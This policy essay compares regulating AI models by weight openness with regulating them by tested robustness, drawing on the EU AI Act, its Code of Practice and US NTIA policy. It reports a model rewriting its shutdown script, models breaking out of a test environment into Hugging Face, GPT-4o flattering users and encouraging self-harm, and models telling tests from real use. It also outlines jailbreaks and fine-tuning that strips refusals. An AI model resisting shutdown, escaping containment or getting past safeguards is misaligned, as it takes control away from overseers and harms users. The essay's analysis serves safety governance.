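# Regulating AI models by weight openness or by tested robustness

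## Open weights, safeguards and robustness

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, can attempt almost any task a user types in, including harmful ones. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop harmful use. Governments that regulate these models have to decide which models each duty should apply to. Some rules sort models by openness, meaning whether the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download. Other proposals would test how well each model's safeguards hold, or would place duties on the developer as a whole. Openness is far easier to check than the strength of a safeguard, but how well it indicates that strength depends largely on what the download includes and what stays with the developer.

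### Weights and degrees of access

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer runs the model on a very large set of examples and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs, so the weights hold what the model has learned. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that the company released for download. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train. Its weights fit in a file of about 65 gigabytes, and anyone who has the file can run the model on a single high-end chip while avoiding nearly all of the expense of creating it.

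There are several options between keeping that file secret and publishing it. Solaiman (2023) set them out as a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The table condenses a more recent version from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

| Degree of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
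| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Order a customised version, which stays on the provider's computers | GPT-5 |
| Public weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Public weights, code and data | Also study how the developer trained it, with or without licence limits on use | BLOOM (with limits) |

The top three rows describe closed models, whose weights never leave the developer. Anything from the fourth row down is an open-weight model.

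Hosted fine-tuning falls between releasing a model's weights and offering access only to the finished model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. In the hosted version, the customer supplies the examples and the provider does the training. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out that the provider can then inspect and filter the training data, which it can't do once the weights are on someone else's machine. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing ones after January 6, 2027.

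Licences vary just as much. OpenAI released its two models under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, together with a usage policy. Meta's Llama models carry restrictive terms and come without their training code, so they usually do not count as open source. The EU AI Act defines open-source models more narrowly, requiring a free and open-source licence along with public weights, architecture and usage information. Restrictive terms may not achieve much. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite the allegation that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it. They conclude that governance should focus more on who can technically get the weights than on what the licence permits.

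A downloaded model is not much use without a computer that can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access because many people who could legally download a model lack the computing infrastructure to serve it. Where a model runs also affects enforcement. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in its 2024 report on open weights that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Takedown requests can be sent to the operators of those data centres, but they are much less effective against a small model that runs on a laptop.

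### Safeguards in the model and around it

Some safeguards are in the weights. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for its open-weight models, then trained them to refuse requests for illicit advice and to resist attempts to talk them out of refusing. Other safeguards are outside the model. A provider can filter out dangerous inputs or outputs, monitor accounts, check who its customers are, cut off a user, or withdraw the model.

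Only safeguards trained into a model are reliably included when someone downloads its weights. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can switch them off. The developer also cannot monitor accounts, because people don't need one to run a downloaded model, and it cannot withdraw copies that people already have. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the old version, which it could not have done if users had been running their own downloaded copies.

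An open-weight model comes with its trained-in safeguards intact, but anyone who obtains the weights can undo them with further training. A safety result for the original model also does not automatically apply to the versions that others build from it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes this point in its proposed safety checklist.

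OpenAI made the same division when it called its document a "model card" rather than a "system card", because other people would build the systems around these models, and some would need to add safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted products. A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can put strong filters around it, and a company with a closed model can fail to do so. Openness therefore indicates which safeguards a user can remove, but not how good those safeguards were.

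### Capability, propensity and robustness

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Refusal training acts mainly on propensities, so a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still know how. Filtering the training data instead aims to keep the model from learning it.

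*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate, and so is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skill alone would suggest. The paper models capabilities and propensities differently. The chance of success rises as a model's capability exceeds the difficulty of the task. For a propensity, each task has a lower and an upper bound, and the model does well when its tendency falls between them. A financial adviser, for example, can be too cautious or too reckless. The same applies to refusal, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless.

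CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models expects providers to assess propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as capabilities. Testing the capabilities of an open-weight model takes some care because attackers can fine-tune it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b as released, then fine-tuned copies for harm to find out what an attacker could get from it. Even those copies stayed below the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks.

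Robustness is a matter of how well safe behaviour holds under pressure, and researchers apply the pressure in three ways:

- **Prompts.** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, for instance by wrapping a harmful request in a role-play. Anyone who can use a model can try this, open or closed.
- **Further training.** Someone with the weights can change them to strip out refusals, which is one form of tampering. It can also happen by accident: Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning by well-meaning users weakened safeguards without standard evaluations picking it up.
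- **Changed context.** A model may behave differently once it leaves the setting of the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it used to be.

Robustness to one kind of pressure is weak evidence of robustness to others. A model can resist every known jailbreak and still stop refusing harmful requests after some further training, which is the pressure that matters most when the weights are public.

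### Attack success rate and the resilience gap

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the safeguards should prevent. Its weakness is that some models give unsafe answers even when nobody attacks them. The resilience gap corrects for this by comparing the same model with and without the attack:

RG = safe rate at baseline − safe rate under attack

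Suppose a tester puts 200 harmful requests to a model in plain words and gets 190 safe responses, a safe rate of 95%. The tester then rewrites the same requests as jailbreaks and gets 150 safe responses, or 75%. The attack success rate is 25%, and the resilience gap, which is the drop in the safe rate, is 20 percentage points. The two figures differ by five points because the model already gave unsafe responses to 5% of the plain requests.

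*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, applied this method to eight open-weight models. It used 264 requests across eleven categories of harm. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The benchmark covers only single prompts, so it provides no evidence about further training.

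The increase in the unsafe rate under attack can be misleading without the rates themselves. For requests about violent crime, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, an increase of 15.11 points. For suicide and self-harm, it rose from 14.06% to 16.05%, an increase of 1.99 points. The models were about equally unsafe under attack in both categories. The increase for self-harm was smaller because the unsafe rate was already high without an attack.

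Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether the models detected the jailbreaks and refused, the models misinterpreted the disguised requests, or the automated judge misinterpreted the answers.

The judge made substantial errors when checked against human labels, passing 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagging 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. These error rates cannot have held across the whole benchmark, because wrongly flagging 37.9% of safe responses would have produced an overall unsafe rate at least that high, and the reported rates were far lower. The size of the error in the main results is therefore unknown, and a gap of seven or eight points is best treated as approximate.

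Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Some researchers count any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, while others require real help with the harmful goal. The rate also depends on the number of tries allowed. If each attempt on a model succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries gets through the same model about 40% of the time.

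### Marginal risk

Even a model with weak safeguards may add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools already allow. NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal:

1. It is greater with public weights than with the same sort of model kept closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller models.
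3. It comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models already in circulation.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI compared a version it had fine-tuned for harm with existing open models. On most of its biology evaluations, at least one existing model came close to the fine-tuned version, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

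An obvious weakness of that reasoning is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one. NTIA also worried that, because researchers mostly study models that are already out, proof that a release was dangerous may arrive only when nobody can take it back.

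### Openness as a regulatory proxy

Because risk is hard to measure directly, rules often rely on a regulatory proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for the risk. The best-known example is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) accepts compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but rejects it as a basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says compute's main advantage is that it is easy to use. Better measures tend to be harder to obtain, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) gives the example of usage statistics after release, which can track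 risk well.

Openness is even easier to check, since an official can find out in minutes whether a model's weights are available for download. But open-weight models vary widely. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others.

Any proxy can miss a dangerous model that lacks the feature the rule looks for, or burden a sound model that has it. Changing a numerical threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this tradeoff for compute as of March 2025. Models at a threshold of 10^25 operations might already have dangerous capabilities, while a threshold of 10^24 would be more cautious but might create unnecessary work. Weights are either public or not, so a rule based purely on openness cannot be adjusted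 this way.

How much the second error matters depends on the duty. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends rough proxies, at least until agencies can evaluate risks well themselves, for light duties such as registering a model with the government, where a mistake does little harm. For a rule that stops a developer from deploying a model, it recommends careful cost-benefit analysis. This seems right, so judging an openness category requires knowing which duties it triggers.

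A legislator might impose more duties on open-weight models because nobody can recall them, or fewer because outsiders can study, adapt and build on them. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, and NTIA's 2024 report advised against restricting open weights at that time. If openness adds duties, the rule misses closed models with poor safeguards and burdens robust open ones. An exemption for open models instead lets poorly safeguarded ones through and leaves developers of robust closed models with extra work.

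## What open-source status changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act modestly reduces the paperwork for developers who give a model away under an open-source licence. To qualify, the model must be general-purpose, meet the Act's definition of open source, and not carry systemic risk, a category that covers the most capable models.

The Act covers these points only briefly. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the law. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to follow them.

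### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission gave developers a more concrete test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low, since it is about the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

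The threshold of 10^23 training operations is only a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations just to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose, because it does one thing. A model below the threshold can still count if it is unusually versatile.

Openness does not affect whether a model counts as placed on the market. Uploading weights to a public repository counts, even if the download is free, and so does selling access through an API. The duties fall on the "provider", which the Act defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. For an uploaded model, the provider is the developer, not the website that hosts the file.

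### The duties that fall away

By default, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to regulators on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

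The open-source exemption removes those three duties but leaves two others in place. Every provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A company that doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption has to document its model, but the paperwork is manageable. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, includes a standard form for this documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the form covers items such as licensing, technical specifications, datasets, compute and energy use, and signatories should keep it for at least ten years.

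The legislators gave two reasons for the exemption in recital 102 of the Act. Open-source models can contribute to research, innovation and growth, and a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and usage information has already been highly transparent, so further transparency duties make less sense. The two remaining duties follow from the same reasoning, because, as the European Commission points out, an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

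The transparency argument is weaker for testing. Anyone with the weights can run their own tests on a model, but the weights don't show which tests the developer ran or what it found. The exemption removes the requirement to document this. However, the Act doesn't require any developer to do adversarial testing on models below the systemic-risk class, so for those models the exemption spares open-source developers some record-keeping but no robustness testing.

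### Licence, payment and published information

To count as free and open-source, a licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the exemption does not apply. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components
- a requirement for extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users
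- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Meta's Llama 4 licence has a clause of the third kind, which applies above 700 million monthly users. A developer may still require people to give credit or to share modified versions under comparable terms.

The guidelines are unclear about which safety restrictions an open-source licence can include. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond those about credit and onward sharing. A later one allows specific, safety-oriented terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. The later paragraph is presumably an exception to the earlier one. A model such as BLOOM, whose licence lists forbidden uses, could qualify or not depending on how an official judged each item. The Commission also accepts reasonable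 security measures at the point of download, such as checking who the user is, if they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The developer must also not monetise the model, and monetisation is defined fairly broadly. It includes charging businesses while letting academics use the model for free, and requiring users to buy support. It also includes hosting the model exclusively on the developer's own site and charging for access or showing advertisements there. Collecting personal data in return for access counts too, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. Developers can still sell optional extras, including premium versions with more advanced features. A company that publishes its weights and also sells a hosted version should therefore keep the exemption, since nobody has to buy the hosted version to use the model.

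Finally, the provider has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The usage information includes at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company would need to build it into a product. The list does not include the training data, the training code or the results of any safety test.

### Open-washing

Critics use "open-washing" to describe marketing a model as open source while withholding much of what open source normally includes. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone can read the code and rebuild the program from it. Rebuilding a language model requires its training data and training code, so the weights alone are not enough. The complaint is stronger in the EU, where the label exempts companies from some legal duties and so gives them a reason to claim it.

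The Commission's conditions deny the exemption to a company that advertises a model as "open" but releases it under a non-commercial licence or caps the number of users. But a company that uses a permissive licence can keep its training data and code secret and still qualify. Outsiders then have to rely on the summary of training content, which describes the data without supplying it.

This seems fair as a complaint about the word, but it is easy to overstate as a safety worry because the exemption doesn't cover the most capable models. Regulators and downstream companies mainly lose documentation on smaller models, including evaluation results. If that loss matters, the simplest remedy would be to require open-source developers to publish those results too. Requiring the full training data would help more with reproducibility, but it wouldn't show how well a model resists attack.

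### Where systemic risk begins

A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. According to a Commission FAQ, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation.

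The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers book computing capacity in advance, so they may have to notify before training ends. Compute estimates may be off by up to 30%. Compute used to generate private synthetic training data counts towards the total, but compute used to train a larger "parent" model does not count when the developer distils it (trains a smaller model to imitate it).

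The 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b allow a rough calculation. Each H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that:

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

That is under a third of the threshold. The estimate could be too low if OpenAI used a faster number format or generated a lot of synthetic data, but it puts the model outside the presumption, and the Apache 2.0 licence probably qualifies the model for the exemption. The AI Act probably did not require the harmful fine-tuning test that OpenAI ran before release.

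A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue, for example with benchmark results, that the model is less capable than its compute suggests and so does not belong in the class. The provider may not rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a highly capable model with excellent safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Robustness therefore has no more effect on the classification than openness does, but it becomes relevant afterwards, when the provider has to show what it has done about the risk.

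An open-source model with systemic risk loses the open-source exemption, so its provider must meet the documentation duties and appoint an EU representative. The provider also has additional duties under Article 55, which the European Commission summarises in another FAQ. It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

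### Three invented models

The table applies these rules to three hypothetical language models. Each was trained on a broad range of text and is free to access, and its developer has published the weights, architecture and usage information. The Commission has not designated any of them as a model with systemic risk.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 10^24 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
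| Licence | Free and open-source | Non-commercial | Free and open-source |
| General-purpose? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open source under the Act? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Systemic risk presumed? | No | No | Yes |
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for downstream companies | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
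| Evaluation with adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Models A and B could be the same file, in which case they would refuse the same requests and fail under the same attacks. They would also be equally useful to a criminal, since licence terms would not deter one. The developer of B could quickly remove three duties by changing the licence.

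A and C are equally open, but only C needs adversarial testing, because it was trained with more compute. Withdrawing the weights would not reduce a developer's duties. A closed model trained with 10^24 operations has the same duties as B, and a closed model trained with 3 × 10^25 has the same duties as C. The AI Act is more lenient on documentation for open models, but its testing requirements depend on a model's capability, usually estimated from training compute.

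### Open weights in the Code of Practice

Openness matters differently once a model is in the systemic-risk class. Recital 110 of the Act lists release strategy and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk. The Code of Practice covers these factors in terms closer to instructions.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle that a signatory should complete at least before placing a model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. CSET notes that the process also applies before a significant update. Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which may be based on user access. Moving a model from a hosted service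 to public download would be an obvious trigger point.

Under Measure 5.1 of the Code, safeguards should be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. How robust they must be depends partly on how the company plans to release the model. A company can point to its filters and its control over fine-tuning for a closed model, but not for an open-weight one. On paper, this makes the requirement considerably more demanding for open weights, although the wording is the same for everyone.

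Each company that signs the Code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The Code sets no maximum attack success rate and does not specify how much hostile fine-tuning a model must withstand.

Release strategy is also a safeguard. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists staged access among the Code's possible mitigations, alongside filtering the training data. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a version that starts with API access for registered users and widens only after monitoring has gone well. This gives a company time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. It is much less useful for finding weaknesses to attacks that require the weights, because API users can't attempt them.

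The Code's security commitment requires a signatory to protect a model's weights against theft only until it publishes them, because anyone can then download them. The commitment also does not cover a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This is marginal-risk reasoning, so each capable open release lowers the protection that the next closed model needs.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, adopted a more explicit policy on December 3, 2026. The AI Act does not require this policy, but it shows what a concrete release rule could look like. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), hosted and open-weight release now need separate approvals. DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.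 A model that trails the best open model in an area can be released under standard procedures. If a model matches leading closed models, DeepSeek can release its weights only after documenting a safety margin below critical thresholds.

Before any open-weight release, DeepSeek also plans to retest the model without its external filters. In a recent evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's guardrails active and 40% without them, so testing only the hosted version would have missed most of that behaviour. But an attacker can go beyond removing filters, which is easy, and train the model further to remove its refusals. The Code singles out such training, but the retest that ChinaTechNews describes does not include it.

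### People who modify a model

Someone who downloads Model C and trains away its refusals makes it more dangerous, but probably takes on no duties as a provider. The Commission treats a person who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Model C, a third is 10^25 operations, the same amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

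The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the compute criterion. It set the threshold high to spare the many companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and it works well for them. But compute is a poor measure of how a modification affects safeguards. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle argue that removing safeguards changes systemic risk enough to make someone a provider, though its FAQ states that most fine-tuning falls outside the rules.

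This leaves the original provider responsible for anticipating how others will modify the model. According to the guidelines, a provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above the threshold, which suggests that the Commission expects it to foresee the effects of those below. Hostile fine-tuning is foreseeable, so the provider of an open-weight model in the systemic-risk class would struggle to justify an assessment that ignored it.

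### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks, order a model's recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

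The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

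The EU's capacity to enforce the Act is limited. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff as enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

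The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, left the 10^25 presumption and the open-source exemption unchanged. The official text as of July 27, 2026 marks every passage that the package altered, and there are no such marks in Article 51 or Article 53. The main delays concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those integrated into regulated products.

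Recall is the weakest of the Commission's new powers over open-weight models. The Commission can order a provider to stop distributing a model, and repositories might also remove their copies, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Fines and orders can still influence what the provider does next, but only the assessment before release can keep that model's weights from spreading.

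## How US policy has treated open weights since 2023

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Some states have placed duties on large developers, but federal policy on open weights has come mostly from executive orders and agency reports, which a new president can discard. The Biden administration studied whether to restrict open weights and decided to wait. The Trump administration promoted open weights, then in 2026 set up a voluntary review for the most capable models. According to press reports, the administration first excluded open-weight models from that review, then prepared to include the most capable ones.

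### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government how they protected the weights and how the models performed in adversarial tests. This applied whether or not a company planned to publish the weights. The order only requested advice on publication itself, giving the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks, benefits and possible regulation of powerful models with "widely available" weights. The task went to NTIA, the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications.

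Weights counted as widely available if the public could download or otherwise obtain them, regardless of the licence terms. This made the American category broader than the EU's open-source one.

The study covered "dual-use foundation models". NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) says the order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

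A model met this definition even if its safeguards prevented users from accessing the dangerous capabilities. This is sensible for models with public weights, because users can remove the safeguards. It also means robustness did not affect which models the study covered, just as it does not affect which models the EU classifies as posing systemic risk.

The size requirement soon became outdated. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to qualify. NTIA also pointed to biological design tools with only hundreds of millions of parameters. It accepted parameter counts and training compute as a first step in identifying models to scrutinize, but wanted the government to develop better measures.

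### How NTIA weighed the risks

NTIA asked for comments on open-weight models in February 2024, received 332, and published its report that July. NTIA counted only marginal risk, the risk these models add beyond that of the alternatives, to avoid restricting them more tightly than alternatives that were about as dangerous.

Publishing a model's weights lets users remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. Running it locally protects data such as a hospital's patient records but also hides misuse. NTIA cited Mixtral 8x7B as an example of a developer giving up control. The French company Mistral AI released the model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control distribution.

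NTIA acknowledged that people could also jailbreak closed models or weaken them through hosted fine-tuning, but it judged that open-weight models had significantly fewer safeguards overall. If closed models are easy to jailbreak, a criminal gains less from downloading an open one, so the marginal risk of open weights is smaller. Better safeguards on closed models would make the same open-weight release look more dangerous. Marginal risk is still the right measure for deciding whether to restrict a release, but it may be low only because every available model is poorly protected.

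NTIA also identified benefits of open weights, which let less wealthy organisations take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large companies, and allow people to use a model without sharing their data with its developer.

### Three options and the case for waiting

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three options: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring, along with some support for the benefits of open models.

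NTIA did not recommend restrictions, mainly because it concluded that the evidence on marginal risk did not justify them at the time. It also concluded that the evidence did not rule out restrictions in the future. A ban would have made evidence harder to collect, because researchers, regulators and companies learn about open-weight models partly by using them.

NTIA's *Recommendations* also objects on practical grounds that restrictions would substantially burden people who build with open models. Restrictions would raise legal and constitutional questions too, and NTIA wanted the government to consult First Amendment experts, presumably because publishing weights may count as protected speech. Their effectiveness would also depend heavily on other countries adopting similar rules, because an American ban would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights that Americans could download.

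The argument that regulators should wait for more evidence is weaker than the practical arguments. Waiting carries little risk if a regulator can correct a mistake later, but NTIA itself stressed that nobody can reliably undo a release. It proposed watching for warning signs before dangerous capabilities reached open-weight models, so the case for waiting depended on the government setting up that monitoring.

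### Collect, evaluate, act

In the first of the monitoring plan's three steps, the government would collect evidence, partly by encouraging audits of AI models and requiring them where it had the authority. NTIA particularly wanted audits of closed models more capable than the best open-weight ones, because closed models' capabilities were a good indication of what open models would later be able to do.

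NTIA advised against restricting open weights, but it recommended criteria for deciding which models to test before their weights became widely available. It also recommended making the results public as far as possible.

In the second step, officials would compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance. Each risk on the government's list would have at least one early indicator, a threshold for it, and a set of possible responses. For example, an agency worried about automated hacking could track how often leading closed models break into a set of test networks, and prepare a response for when the success rate passes a set level.

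NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time officials have to respond between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open-weight models matching it. Restrictions work best within that time. Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous capability on January 1 and open models match it on September 1. If officials take three months to confirm the finding and another six to issue a rule, the rule comes out on October 1, a month after people could first download models with that capability.

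Audits of closed models are better at predicting the capabilities of comparable open-weight models than at predicting how well their safeguards will work. If an auditor tests a hosted model with its filters on, a low attack success rate may mostly reflect the filters, which will not protect a downloaded model. To learn what a comparable open-weight model might do in an attacker's hands, the auditor has to test the closed model without its filters and, preferably, after hostile fine-tuning. This method also stops working if an open-weight model gains a capability before closed models do.

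In the final step, the government would act if marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. The strictest option was to prevent any public access to a model, even through an API. The government could also allow only hosted access, give the weights to vetted researchers, or require websites to keep restricted weights off their platforms. NTIA thought many of the best measures would not involve weights. For instance, if a model helped people create dangerous physical objects, the government could control the materials.

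NTIA conceded that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. Its report was also only advisory. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, less than six months after NTIA published the report.

### The export rule and the AI Action Plan

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the first US export controls on model weights in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025). Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not apply to published weights. The department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

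The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, because restricting them would have achieved little when anyone could download a better one. A more capable open release would therefore have reduced the protection required for closed models, as with the security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice. A company could also have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights, which would have made them available in the countries the rule was meant to keep them from.

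The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, two days before most of its requirements took effect. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with other countries. The decision had little to do with open weights and changed nothing for developers who published their models.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, went further and encouraged open models. It argued that start-ups could use them without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments could use them with sensitive data, and that academic research needed them. It also argued that there would be a strategic benefit if American open models became standard worldwide. Developers would still decide whether to publish their models, while the government would improve access to computing power and help smaller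 businesses adopt open models. The plan assigned NTIA, which had studied the risks a year earlier, to bring people together to promote that adoption.

The plan took a different approach to China, directing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The directive covers models based on their developer's country rather than their openness, and then tests their behaviour. Openness still makes the work easier, because CAISI can download an open-weight model without the developer's help.

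### The June 2026 order

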